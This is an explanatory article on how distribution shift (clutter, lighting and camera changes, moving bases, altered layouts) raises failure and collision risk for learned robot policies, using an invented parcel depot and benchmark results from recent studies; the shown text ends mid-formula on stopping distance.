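# Assessing Distribution-Shift Risk for AI Agents in Robotics and Logistics

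## What is distribution shift for a robot, and why is it a safety risk?

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained or tested a robot and the conditions the robot meets in use. The difference can be in which situations occur or in how often they occur. The problem has grown as more robots run on learned models instead of hand-written rules, because a learned model can work dependably across the conditions in its training data and fail when conditions are only slightly different. A robot controlled by such a model can then drop a load or injure a person.

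A robot's policy is the model that turns what the robot senses, and any instruction, into actions. Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, write it as π(a | h, c), the probability of each possible sequence of next actions a, given the history h of the robot's past observations and actions and a context c, such as a written instruction. Engineers often train a policy by imitation. Human operators steer the robot through a task many times, and training adjusts the model until it gives the operators' actions high probability. A policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, in simulation or on a real robot. The success rate is the share of rollouts that finish the task, and the collision-free success rate is the share that finish it without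 unsafe contact.

Conditions are in-distribution if they fall within the range and mix covered by a stated reference set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. The reference set needs to be stated because the field has no agreed definition of OOD data and authors often leave theirs implicit, as *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) points out. A robot has at least two candidate reference sets: the data used to train the policy and the trials used to measure its success rate. Suppose a supplier trains on recordings from thirty sites, some of them dim, and then runs acceptance tests in one bright hall. Dim light is in-distribution relative to the training data but OOD relative to the tests, so the measured success rate is no evidence of how well the robot works in dim light.

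Even with the training data as the reference, the point where distribution shift begins is hard to locate. Agia's (2026) Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, argues that with modern policies it is hard to tell whether a situation lies within the training data and whether the data around it are dense enough to support reliable behaviour. A change too slight for an onlooker to notice may make a policy unreliable.

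### A depot in June and in December

In this invented example, a wheeled robot with an arm moves parcels from roll cages to a conveyor in a depot. The supplier trained and tested it there in June, when each cage held a few stray parcels besides the ones to be moved, the aisles stayed where they were, and a typical job took about 12 skills (short behaviours such as driving to a cage, grasping a parcel or setting it down). In peak season, the cages are overfull, temporary staff walk the floor, the manager has moved some racking to make room, and a job takes 40 skills.

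Engineers define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and risk as a function of how likely and how severe an undesired event is. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives this definition, which comes from the American military standard MIL-STD-882. The simplest such function is probability times severity. If one grasp in a hundred drops a parcel and the average drop costs £20, the risk from drops is 20 pence a grasp.

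December can raise both the chance of a failure and the harm it causes. Overfull cages make a bad grasp more likely, and a parcel that would have landed on bare concrete in June may land on someone's foot. A lower success rate does not necessarily mean more danger, because a robot that stops and waits for help whenever a cage looks wrong will finish fewer jobs but hurt nobody.

Depots have long managed severity by keeping people away from machines. Kojima, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control*, describe factories and warehouses as closed environments where restricted entry removes or minimises physical risk and an emergency stop button handles most of the rest. They expect robots built on large pretrained models to move from such places into homes and restaurants. The invented depot suggests that a warehouse can also stop being a closed environment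 once temporary staff share the aisles with the machines.

### Kinds of shift

What a robot sees can change while the right response stays the same. In December, for example, parcels come in shiny red wrapping, but a gripper should pick them up the same way. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the relation between an input and its correct answer, p(y | x), does not. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images.

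Some changes in appearance do much more harm than others. *EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports results for π0, a well-known VLA, on simulated tabletop tasks with controlled variations. π0 succeeded in 94.2% of rollouts under the original conditions, 79.6% under altered lighting, and 15.8% when the camera was changed. A person watching would see the same job in all three conditions.

The way objects behave physically can change with no visible sign. A carton that held jumpers in June may hold wine in December, and a grip firm enough for the jumpers may let the wine slip. The camera image is identical but the correct action is different, so p(y | x) itself has changed. Sinha and colleagues treat changes in the underlying process as concept shift. In their example, a learned model of a drone's flight becomes dangerously inaccurate as the drone's actuators gradually wear. In the depot,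 a weight sensor might detect the change in the carton's contents, but more cameras would not.

Third, people may ask the robot to do something different. In June the instruction was always to empty the cage onto the conveyor, but in December the shift leader wants soft sacks taken out first. Mehta and colleagues stress that a new object can be close to the training data in meaning and still call for a different action. For example, a policy that learned to grasp mugs may struggle with a bottle or a bowl. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) reports experiments on one method of adapting a policy with little data. The adapted policy coped with changes in what it observed, and with changed starting states that needed no new behaviour. It could not handle shifts that demanded new grasps or strategies, and it failed when the target was swapped for a categorically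 different object.

In the last kind of shift, only the frequency of known conditions changes. Suppose the depot robot succeeds on 99% of rigid boxes and 90% of soft bags throughout the year. With nine boxes to every bag, it fails on an average of 19 parcels per thousand. With equal numbers of each, it fails on 55, even though the supplier tested both types.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, makes the same point with an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who reverses the numbers measures 86%. At the actual ratio in Germany, about three dogs to four cats, accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers worked correctly, but the customer can't use either result. A robot's success rate has the same defect unless it is reported with the mix of conditions in which it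 was measured.

### Why robots differ from image classifiers

A robot's actions change what its sensors pick up next, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph it receives. Suppose the depot robot grips a carton two centimetres off centre, and the carton tilts as it rises. The operators who recorded the training data gripped their cartons squarely, so the policy has few examples of tilted ones and its next movement is less reliable. A corner catches on the cage, the cage rolls, and the robot is now in a situation that appears nowhere in its data, even though the cage and lighting were ordinary at the start of the day. Agia attributes failures outside the training data partly to this process, in which prediction errors compound on states that the policy itself brought about. Longer jobs give errors more opportunities to compound.

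Policies can also carry on after a failed step as though it had worked. In one failure in *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a robot missed its grasp on a black bowl and then moved its empty gripper along the usual path towards the plate.

Sinha and colleagues add two further differences. First, the inputs within one trip are correlated. A car's vision model trains on shuffled images from many kinds of weather but meets only one kind on any particular drive. In the depot, a failing lamp above one dock affects every grasp made there that night, so a hundred grasps under it are much weaker evidence than a hundred spread over the year. Second, the robot's own behaviour can cause shift. Their drone learns models of how others move around it from data gathered while flying slowly and cautiously, and those models become unreliable once it flies aggressively. A depot manager can cause a similar shift by raising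 the driving speed by a third to meet December volumes, even if the depot's layout stays the same.

From this they argue for a system-level view. Machine-learning research usually measures how far a model's accuracy falls on independently drawn OOD samples. They say a roboticist should ask whether the whole robot stays competent when it uses the model repeatedly in a feedback loop, over a single decision, a complete task, and the months in which engineers collect data and retrain. The consequences of an error depend on the rest of the system and on the moment. The drone is less likely to collide if it fails to detect an unfamiliar bird far away than if it misses a tree close by. The depot robot can harmlessly misjudge a parcel on the far side of the hall, but missing a person who has just stepped behind it could cause serious injury unless a separate sensor cuts power to the wheels. This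 is a good reason to base an assessment on rollouts with all the robot's safeguards running, and to treat accuracy figures for its components as clues.

Unfamiliar observations are therefore an imperfect warning of failure. Policies trained on a lot of data can often handle brief, mild departures from it, according to *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), so the paper's method scores how unfamiliar the observations are over a sliding window of time instead of reacting to one odd frame. Failures also occur in conditions that look normal. π0 succeeded 94.2% of the time under the original conditions, which means it failed nearly six times in a hundred. Sinha and colleagues note that a model may predict badly on rare inputs even when the test distribution equals the training distribution, because a finite dataset contains few of them.

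### Hard conditions and unfamiliar ones

A condition is unfamiliar if the reference set contains little or nothing like it, and hard if the robot often fails in it. Unfamiliar conditions are not always hard, though people often confuse the two properties. In *MotionForge*, Liu, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained seven policies in simulation on tasks with moving objects, using one object speed per task, and then tested them at slower and faster speeds that were new to them. Most policies did as well as before or better when objects moved more slowly, because they had more time to sense, compute and correct. They generally did worse when objects moved faster. An alarm that responded only to unfamiliar speeds would treat the two cases alike.

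At the depot, the June data included many cases of a flat parcel at the very back of a cage, and the robot often dropped it. Red wrapping paper never appeared in the data, but it may be harmless.

An assessor needs to know which property is at work because each calls for a different remedy and allows different predictions. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) offers a way to estimate how much each contributes to a drop in performance. The method was designed for prediction models, including one that predicted people's employment status with 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. An assessor could apply it to robots by treating each rollout as one example, with the starting conditions as the input and failure as the error.

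The method compares June and December through a shared mix, S, which gives most weight to conditions common in both seasons. To build S, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two datasets apart and treat as shared the examples it cannot confidently place. Write F_J(S) for the failure rate that June's outcomes would give on the shared mix, F_D(S) for the rate that December's outcomes would give on it, and so on. The rise in failures then splits exactly:

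F_D(D) − F_J(J) = [F_J(S) − F_J(J)] + [F_D(S) − F_J(S)] + [F_D(D) − F_D(S)]

Suppose failures rise from 2% to 10%, with F_J(S) at 5% and F_D(S) at 6%. The first bracket is 3 points and comes from meeting June's difficult cases more often. Engineers can work on that with data they already hold, for instance by giving those cases more weight in training. The middle bracket is 1 point and comes from conditions that look the same but now turn out differently, like the cartons of wine. To reduce it, engineers need fresh data or an extra measurement. The remaining 4 points come from conditions that June rarely or never contained, so engineers have to record new data in those conditions.

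The split needs rollouts from December, so it can explain a drop afterward but cannot forecast one. With a good estimate of the December mix, an assessor could have predicted the first 3 points from June's records, but no number of June rollouts would have revealed the last 4. A pre-deployment assessment therefore needs a description of the coming conditions that assessors can measure in advance and compare with the conditions the robot has already encountered.

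Clutter and mobility are two workplace features that can be measured. Clutter means objects irrelevant to the task that hide the target, resemble it or block the robot's path. Depot staff can measure it by counting the parcels within a hand's width of the target, or by estimating how much of the target the camera can see. Mobility means movement of the robot's own base and of the people, vehicles and goods around it. Staff can measure it by driving speed, walking speed or the number of people who cross an aisle in an hour. Operators can also use quantities like these to define an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which they permit a robot to work.

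Planning horizon is the number of steps or skills that must go right, in order, for a task to succeed. Researchers measure it in different ways. Liu and colleagues classify a task as long-horizon if a reference execution takes more than 8 seconds and involves at least two skills in sequence, or takes more than 20 seconds regardless of how many skills it involves. They warn against treating the label as a measure of difficulty. For a depot, counting skills is more practical, because the manager can see from the dispatch list that the jobs go from 12 to 40 skills before the robot moves.

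## How much does clutter raise the risk of failure?

In large simulated tests published in 2025 and 2026, clutter cut most robot policies' success rates by roughly 10 to 35 percentage points. In the test that counted collisions both with and without clutter, the collision rate rose two to three times as much as the success rate fell. Training on cluttered scenes recovers much, but not all, of the lost success. These tests used household objects. The warehouse evidence comes from purpose-built picking systems, which fail far less often but do a narrower job.

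### How clutter causes failure

Clutter can hide so much of the target that the robot can't recognise it or judge where to grip it. In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) tested policies in scenes where other objects covered up to half of the target. Success rates fell steeply until about a fifth of the target was hidden, then levelled off for most policies. SpatialVLA's success rate fell to zero at the highest level of occlusion.

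The robot can also reach for the wrong object. In the same study, one robot grasped a screwdriver instead of a spoon, and another took a tin of Spam instead of a can of 7UP. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) sorted 611 simulated attempts to pick an object out of clutter by outcome. The three policies succeeded in 92 attempts and touched a wrong object in 157. In another 159 they reached the right object but failed to grip it, in 26 they hit something on the way, and in 177 they touched no object at all. Wrong-object errors accounted for almost all of the difference in success between sparse and crowded scenes.

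Clutter may block a robot's path to an object even after the robot has found it. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) shows a simulated robot knocking down a bottle while carrying another object past it. A controller that checks for collisions before moving may find no safe route and keep the robot still, which delays the task but doesn't break anything.

How much each of these matters depends on the job. In June the depot robot had to empty the whole cage, so it could start with whichever parcel was easiest to reach, and picking a different parcel than it intended did little harm. Once the shift leader wants soft sacks out first, the same cage becomes harder, because the robot has to tell sacks from cartons and may have to reach past other parcels to get to them.

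### How to measure clutter

The simplest measure of clutter is the number of objects, but researchers count different things. *Distracted Robot* counts everything irrelevant on the table. Guru and colleagues count only objects within a small radius of the target. In RoboPRO, the obstacles all stand in the space the arm sweeps through in a successful demonstration. Six obstacles in that space hinder the arm more than six objects scattered over a table, so an assessor can't apply a threshold from one study to another without checking which objects each one counts.

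A count also ignores what the objects look like. Rasouli, Alban and colleagues therefore use feature congestion, a measure from research on human vision. It scores an image by how much colour, contrast and orientation vary across it at several scales, so one cup on a plain table scores low and a jumble of bright packets at odd angles scores high. Because a single image misses objects hidden behind others, the team computes the score from the robot's viewpoint and from above, then combines the two into dual-view feature congestion (DvFC).

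When they sorted their scenes into eight bands by DvFC, success generally fell as DvFC rose, both in simulation and on a real robot. The decline was uneven, but the real-robot bands averaged only 27 scenes each, so chance could explain most of the unevenness there. DvFC seems to track difficulty across similar scenes. It is less clearly useful for comparing sites, because a textured background raises the score even if nothing is in the way.

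In a depot, the measure could be misleadingly low or high. A cage packed tight with identical brown cartons might score low even though the gripper has no room to move, and shiny red wrapping would raise the score without making any parcel harder to lift. Amazon's engineers use measures closer to the physical problem. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that picks packages from piles on a conveyor. For each package, the system records the number of neighbours, a graph of which packages sit higher than the ones they adjoin, and a map of surface heights around the target. Software can use these to estimate whether another package lies on top of the target, which cannot be read directly from a count or a congestion score.

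### Success rates with and without clutter

*Distracted Robot* uses 6,000 scenes generated in a simulator with photographs of real workplaces as backgrounds. It adds 1 to 12 objects from a set of 61 household items to simple tasks such as lifting a can, stacking cubes or putting a carrot on a plate. π0 succeeded in 71.1% of rollouts in the original scenes and 47.0% in the cluttered ones. CogACT fell from 74.3% to 48.0%, and SpatialVLA from 58.7% to 24.0%. Success dropped with each added object up to about five and then stayed roughly level.

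They repeated the exercise on a real arm with 216 scenes, combining four skills, nine target positions, and 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 distractors. The policy was π0, which they had fine-tuned on demonstrations that showed only the target objects. Success again fell as clutter increased, and the robot sometimes confused the target with a distractor even when there was only one distractor.

RoboPRO covers 80 tasks in simulated offices, studies and kitchens. It trained three policies on 16,000 demonstrations, half of them in cluttered scenes, and ran each policy 1,600 times with no obstacles and 1,600 times with 6 to 15 obstacles. It counts a collision when the robot shifts a non-target object by more than 1 cm, turns one by more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), or presses on furniture with a sustained force above 10 newtons (roughly the weight of 1 kg).

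| Policy in RoboPRO | Success, clean / cluttered | Collision-free success, clean / cluttered | Collisions, clean / cluttered |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 70% / 61% | 66% / 48% | 12% / 32% |
| π0 | 60% / 47% | 56% / 33% | 15% / 45% |
| X-VLA | 50% / 40% | 47% / 28% | 9% / 39% |

Almost all the extra collisions in clutter were with loose objects. π0.5 hit loose objects in 3% of clean rollouts and 27% of cluttered ones, while its rate of hitting furniture barely changed.

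Most of the harm from clutter had already appeared at six obstacles. From zero to six obstacles, π0.5's collision-free success fell by 16 points and its collision rate roughly tripled, but both changed little from six to 15. This doesn't mean that fewer than six obstacles is safe. The experiments included no scenes with one to five, so the full damage may well occur with only two or three.

Clutter lowered success more than any other change in RoboPRO. RoboPRO also tested reworded instructions, blurred images, altered lighting and unseen objects. Across 13 such changes, success fell by an average of only 2 points, though rewording alone lowered it by 6 to 8 points. The image changes were mild, however, and did not include moving or replacing the camera, which badly hurt π0 in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

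The lowest success rates come from MolmoSpaces-CommonSense, in which five policies were tested in 1,000 simulated scenes with objects heaped around the target. None had been trained on the benchmark's scenes. DreamZero did best, picking up the target in 18.0% of scenes, compared with 14.1% for π0.5 and 2.8% for π0. Every policy succeeded less than half as often in scenes with five or more objects near the target as in scenes with none. The best success rate for packing all the objects into a box, a task closer to emptying a cage, was 12.1%.

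Simulation could be distorting these numbers, so Guru and colleagues compared them with 295 real rollouts in medium to heavy clutter. The five policies ranked in the same order in both, and the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.79. With only five data points, this supports using the simulator to choose between policies, but not to estimate their real failure rates.

### How much of the loss is unfamiliarity?

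A policy may fail in clutter because clutter is unfamiliar, hard, or both. RoboPRO has the most useful comparison because it trained four versions of π0.5 on different mixes of data and tested each on 12 tasks of medium difficulty.

| Training demonstrations | Success, clean | Success, cluttered | Collision-free success, cluttered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 clean | 71.2% | 23.8% | 15.8% |
| 8,000 cluttered | 66.7% | 55.4% | 38.3% |
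| 4,000 of each | 77.9% | 50.2% | 36.0% |
| 8,000 of each | 78.7% | 51.3% | 33.7% |

The policy trained only on clean scenes had a success rate 47 points lower in cluttered scenes. Training on the same number of cluttered demonstrations instead recovered 32 of those points. On this comparison, about two thirds of the loss came from unfamiliarity with clutter, and the remaining 16 points are a rough estimate of how much harder cluttered scenes are. Using the policy trained on 4,000 clean and 4,000 cluttered demonstrations as the comparison puts the share due to unfamiliarity at a little over half. Each success rate comes from about 240 rollouts and has a margin of error of around 6 points either way, so the split could easily be off by a tenth or more.

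Two results suggest that the remainder reflects real difficulty and that more of the same data would not reduce it much. Doubling the demonstrations from 4,000 of each kind to 8,000 raised success in clutter by one point. Swapping in obstacles that were absent from training changed success by less than a point, so a policy that has learned to work around obstacles seems to handle unfamiliar ones about as well. The estimate still depends on the model and on the demonstrations, which came from scripted motion planning. A better policy might succeed more often in the same scenes.

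Other retraining experiments also show large but incomplete gains. On the real robot in *Distracted Robot*, adding 45 cluttered demonstrations per skill to the original 42 raised π0's success from 47% to 65% and lowered its collision rate from 38% to 27%. Some of that gain may come from having twice as much data. Pakdamansavoji, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Robotic Manipulation Robustness via NICE Scene Surgery*, added, recoloured or erased distractors in existing images instead of recording new demonstrations. Before training on the edited images, a model that points to the target was right 32.6% of the time among one or two objects and 20.1% among 11 to 15. Afterward it scored 48.1% and 41.4%, so the accuracy lost to heavy clutter fell by almost half.

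The choice of editing method also matters. In one bowl-stacking task in *RoboAug* (2026), a policy trained with the paper's own method still succeeded 90% of the time with ten distractors, while the success rate of a policy trained with a rival method fell from 80% to 55%. On a harder task, putting corn on a plate, the policy trained with the paper's method succeeded only 45% of the time with ten distractors.

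Guru and colleagues suspect that the policies struggle with clutter because of their training data. All five had been fine-tuned on DROID, a large collection of recorded robot demonstrations, and only about 17% of a sample of 396 DROID recordings had four or more objects close to the target. The policies also tended to succeed in the same scenes. Three of them all succeeded in 38 of 1,000 scenes, compared with the five or six expected if their successes were independent. Shared training data would explain this overlap, but so would some scenes being hard for any policy.

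Their test of TiPToP, a modular planner, suggests that difficulty is at least part of the answer. TiPToP uses a vision-language model to identify objects and then plans the arm's motion instead of imitating demonstrations. It did nearly twice as well as the best learned policy but still got much worse as clutter increased. A lack of cluttered demonstrations cannot explain errors in its motions, although its vision model may have had the same trouble telling objects apart.

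Another option is to remove the clutter. *StageCraft* (Pangaonkar, Rath and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to identify, from a few past rollouts, which objects tend to go with failure, and directs the robot to remove them before it starts the task. Success on three real tasks rose by an average of 40 points, but the process added about 200 seconds per attempt. A depot could not spend three minutes preparing each grasp, but a person could thin out an overfull cage, or the robot could always take the topmost parcel, which clears the way for the next one without extra work.

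### Contact that the success rate leaves out

In RoboPRO, clutter lowered π0.5's success rate by 9 percentage points and its collision-free success rate by 18, so a buyer who looked only at the success rate would miss half of the decline. About one in five of its successes in clutter involved shoving something aside or pressing on furniture, compared with about one in 17 in clean scenes.

The size of the gap depends on what counts as a collision. Rasouli, Alban and colleagues counted any touch of a distractor. By that standard, π0 collided in 84% of the simulated scenes, and only 9% of its rollouts finished the task without touching anything. Several of the same researchers later argued in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026) that this rule is too strict. A robot fetching something from a bed may touch the mattress harmlessly, and one in a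 crowded space may have to push things aside. They prefer to count cases where a support object such as a chopping board falls or moves more than 10 cm, a fragile item drops, or a bottle ends up on its side. In their example, a robot puts three appliances into a cabinet but drops one of them, a mixer, along the way and leaves the door open. The usual score considers only final positions and gives the robot three goals out of four, while theirs also penalizes the drop and gives it two.

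Across 20 household tasks, the correction lowered the best policy's average score only from 0.256 to 0.239. This is only weakly reassuring, because the policy often failed to grasp anything or to reach the right place, and so had fewer chances to drop things. More capable policies will have more opportunities to do damage.

Policies that usually succeed at a task can still cause such damage. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, checked simulated rollouts for contact forces above 200 newtons, bystander objects moved by more than 5 mm, tilted loads, slipping grasps and a few other faults. Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of tabletop rollouts, but each broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of them. The ranking by success also did not predict the ranking by safety. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 25 percentage points more often than OpenVLA-7B, but 72.0% of its rollouts were free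 of violations, compared with 77.4% for OpenVLA-7B. In RoboPRO, the most successful policy in clutter also had the fewest collisions, so an assessor can't assume that a more successful policy is either safer or less safe.

Fan and colleagues also grade how severe a violation is. For contact force, their severity index is 0 at the 200-newton limit, rises linearly to 1 at 400 newtons, and stays there for larger forces. A yes-or-no rule would treat a 201-newton contact and a 500-newton impact alike, but the index scores them 0.005 and 1. Depot operators would want a similar index, with limits based on their own losses. Nudging a neighbouring carton by 2 cm inside a cage is a normal part of the work, pushing it over the edge is a defect, and pushing it over when someone is standing there is an accident. None of the simulated scenes contained people.

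Collision-free success rate treats every failure alike, so a robot that fails by knocking things over could score the same as one that fails by stopping. A test report therefore needs the collision rate as well. In RoboPRO, π0.5's success rate was 21 points lower on tasks that chain two to four skills than on single-skill tasks, and its collision rate was 32% instead of 19%. The whole increase in collisions came from failed rollouts. Failed rollouts with a collision rose from 10% to 23% of the total, while successful rollouts with a collision stayed at 9%. RoboPRO attributes this to compounding errors, which carry the robot into unfamiliar situations where it loses its ability to avoid obstacles as well as its ability to finish the task.

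### From kitchen counters to parcel cages

These studies provide little direct evidence about depots. Their scenes are mostly simulated homes and offices with fixed sets of objects, and most of the objects are spaced apart. RoboPRO keeps obstacles at least 5 cm apart, and *Distracted Robot* excludes piles and leaves room around the target for the gripper. In an overfull cage, parcels touch, lean and lie on top of each other, and some sag. MolmoSpaces-CommonSense buries its targets under other objects, but it does not test heavy loads such as fifteen kilograms of cartons.

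Evidence on piles comes from warehouse and factory picking, which uses very different machines. In Amazon's test workcells, the system described by Li, Keipour and colleagues missed 2.23% of a million picks from piles of packages, and a learned adjustment to the position of the suction cups cut that to 1.80% over another million. The planner found no feasible pick about 4.5% of the time, because the arm could not reach a package or would have hit something, and the robot picked up several packages at once in just under 1% of cases. Failures to find a pick were about twice as common as missed picks, but they are safer, because a missed package may fall outside the conveyor, where it can be damaged or jam the cell until a person clears it.

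These rates are far better than any in the household benchmarks, partly because the task is much easier. The robot can pick any package, and suction needs only one exposed face. The system also scores many possible picks before choosing one, so in effect it selects the least cluttered parcel in the pile.

Failures were more common without that selection in data from another Amazon team. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (Wang, van Baar and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of picks from piles of shop goods. In the main set, where the items were mostly unobstructed, 8% of picks failed (about 11 successes per failure). In a smaller set, where the robot tried randomly chosen picks, many on partly covered items, 19% failed (4.4 successes per failure). Part of the difference must come from placing the suction cups at random. The ratios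 may also reflect how the team assembled the data, since its package-picking set has one failure for every two successes, a far higher failure rate than in Amazon's test cells.

The clearest field figures on robots working among packed goods come from *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 100,000 attempts by Amazon robots to place items on crowded fabric shelves in a working warehouse. People checked every outcome. When the robot could place the item into free space, it succeeded 90.7% of the time and caused a defect, such as a dropped or damaged item, 3.6% of the time. When it first had to sweep other items aside, success fell to 66.7% and the defect rate nearly tripled to 9.7%. Sweeping may not explain the whole difference, because the robot did it mainly when no free space was left, so the two groups differed in their shelves and probably in their items.

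Factory systems that handle known parts do better still. The system in *Pickalo* (2026) estimates each part's exact position and orientation, and succeeded on 96% to 99% of grasp attempts across three kinds of object. Over half-hour runs, its median success rate stayed at 97% even as the bins neared empty. Grasp success can overstate performance, however, because perception errors can leave a robot stuck until someone intervenes. *Picking Bins Empty* (2026) therefore also reports the bin clearance rate, the share of parts in the bin that the robot removes. A robot that removes 45 of 50 parts in 46 attempts has a grasp success of 98% and a clearance rate of 90%. If these were parcels in a depot cage, a person would have to reach in beside the machine to remove the last five.

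The depot could produce its own figures fairly cheaply. For every grasp, software can log how much of the parcel the camera saw, how many other parcels touched it, whether anything lay on top, whether the grasp succeeded, and what else moved. June's log would show how quickly failures rise with each measure, but only up to the clutter levels in June's cages. In the household tests, most of the drop in success came with the first five or six objects. If the depot's parcels follow a similar curve, a robot whose June targets had one or two neighbours has been working in easier conditions, and the supplier should pack some trial cages to December levels before anyone relies on June's success rate.

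## What changes when the robot, or everything around it, moves?

When a robot drives between jobs, it starts each job from a slightly different position, and a policy that works from one position often fails from another. In simulated kitchens, one policy's success rate rose from 19% to 47% when the robot first chose a better place to stand. When people and vehicles move around the robot, it has to detect them, predict where they are going and stop in time. Stopping distance grows faster than speed, so a modest increase in speed can turn a near miss into a collision.

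### A different view at every stop

An arm bolted to a bench has the same view of its work every day, but the depot robot parks a few centimetres or a few degrees off its previous position at each cage, and its cameras move with it. Each stop therefore causes a small version of the camera change that hurt π0 so badly in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

Policies that steer the base are sensitive to the camera too. In *The One RING*, Eftekhar, Hendrix and colleagues (2024) tested several such policies on 200 simulated household tasks that require finding a particular kind of object. FLaRe, a policy trained on a two-camera version of the Stretch robot, succeeded in 82.0% of tasks on that version. Its success rate fell to 55.5% and 38.0% with two other camera arrangements on the same robot, and to 21.5% on a different robot.

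The paper's own policy, RING, was trained on a million randomly generated robot bodies that differed in size, turning point and camera placement. It averaged 72.1% across five robot set-ups, none of which it had trained on. On the two-camera Stretch it reached 76.0%, six points below the specialist built for that robot. A depot that buys a specialist therefore gets better performance only while the cameras stay in position.

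The robot's shape matters as well. In the RING simulator, two robots started in the same place and took the same sequence of actions, but one passed under a table and the other hit it. A depot robot changes shape whenever it picks up a long carton, so a gap that was wide enough on the way to the cage may be too narrow on the way back.

### Where the base stops decides what the arm can do

Zheng, Cao and Liu (2026), in *Learning to Move from and for Manipulation Policies*, measured how much the robot's standing position matters. They tested an unchanged arm policy, π0.5, on eight tasks, such as closing a fridge or opening an oven, in simulated kitchens absent from their training data. The robot started 0.5 to 2.5 m away. The policy completed 19.2% of tasks when it ran from the robot's starting position and 47.0% when their method, M4M, moved the base first.

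M4M predicts how likely the arm policy is to succeed from places the robot has not yet visited. During training, the researchers show the arm policy the view from many candidate positions and record its internal activity, which takes little effort because the arm doesn't have to move. They run the task from a smaller set of positions and fit a simple model that predicts success from that activity. A second network then learns to predict the result for any nearby position from the robot's current view. In use, the robot moves 15 cm at a time, looks again, and hands control to the arm policy when moving further no longer seems worthwhile.

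Looking again accounted for about half of the gain. A version that chose a position once, from the starting view, reached 33.3%. This suggests that a robot should check its position when it arrives at a cage instead of relying on a choice it made from across the hall.

Robots also miss the spot they aim for, in this case by about 10 cm. M4M allows for this by averaging each position's score with those of its neighbours. Suppose the arm succeeds 90% of the time from one spot, 10% of the time from just beside it, and 70% of the time from anywhere in a separate, wider area. A robot that aims for the first spot and reaches it half the time would average 50%, so the wider area is a better target.

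If the arm reaches for a remembered location, errors in the base's position and heading add up. If the base is 10 cm off position and 2 degrees off heading, a gripper 80 cm away can miss by nearly 13 cm, because the turn alone moves it almost 3 cm. A camera can correct the reach if the parcel is in view.

The best place for the robot to stand also depends on the policy. Zheng and colleagues ran four arm policies from the same 100 positions around a fridge, and each policy had a different pattern of good and bad positions. Parking spots that engineers have tuned may therefore stop working well after an update to the arm's software, even if the depot hasn't changed.

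### Unfamiliar buildings and old maps

Real robots lose much of their ability when they leave the building where engineers collected their training data. In *SimVLA*, Baik and Lee (2026) trained π0.5 further on 200 demonstrations per task in a mock kitchen, with tasks such as putting a mug in a sink or pouring from a bottle. A two-armed mobile robot then completed 67.8% of the steps in that kitchen, 21.3% in a pantry and 29% in a real home. These figures give credit for partial progress, so the share of tasks it finished can't have been higher.

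The size of the drop is uncertain because the kitchen score covers five tasks, the pantry score three and the home score two, and the home score rests on only 20 attempts. It is much clearer that the policy does worse in changed surroundings, because it also got substantially worse when Baik and Lee rearranged the objects and furniture in the original kitchen. Raising the number of demonstrations from 50 to 200 helped little in the changed conditions. Baik and Lee's own policy, SimVLA, which was trained only in simulation but across many layouts, averaged 54.4% and performed consistently across the three places.

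*Look Before You Move* (2026) reports that a mobile robot controlled by an agent trained only in simulation succeeded 38% of the time. On a separate set of simulated navigation tasks, an agent trained for those tasks succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 55% for one trained on mobile manipulation.

A robot can misjudge its position in a familiar building if the layout changes. Many mobile robots find their position by comparing laser scans or camera images with a stored map and choosing the position that gives the best match. If staff move racking by half a metre, a robot that takes its bearings from that racking may calculate a position half a metre from the true one. Any slow zone drawn on the map then shifts by the same amount on the floor, so the robot may still be at full speed when it reaches the packing tables. The map may also show an open aisle where there is now a pallet.

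Burro, a Philadelphia company that makes wheeled robots for farms and other outdoor sites, describes similar problems from eight years in the field. In *Simulation Didn't Teach us This*, company co-founder Sood (2026) lists sensor interference and changing greenhouses among the conditions that no simulation predicted. He also discusses satellite-positioning errors, which occur when signals bounce off nearby surfaces before they reach the robot. In The Robot Report's *Building robots for unpredictable, infrastructure-free environments* (2026), he adds that satellite positioning is unreliable under a leaf canopy, that one crop row looks different at dawn, midday and dusk, and that a construction site changes every day. He argues that only time in the field can solve these problems.

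This account comes from the company that sells the robots. The column gives no failure rates, so it shows which conditions caused trouble but not how often. On its website, in *Built for the Jobs Your Current Automation Can't Touch*, Burro reports more than 750 robots, over a million hours of data and more than 200,000 autonomous miles. That is about a fifth of a mile per hour of data, so the robots can't have been driving themselves for most of that time. A buyer who wants to know how well a robot drives would do better to ask for failures per mile.

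### How far a robot travels before it stops

A robot that has to stop keeps moving at full speed while it reacts, then slows down as it brakes. With speed v, reaction time t and braking rate a, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/2a

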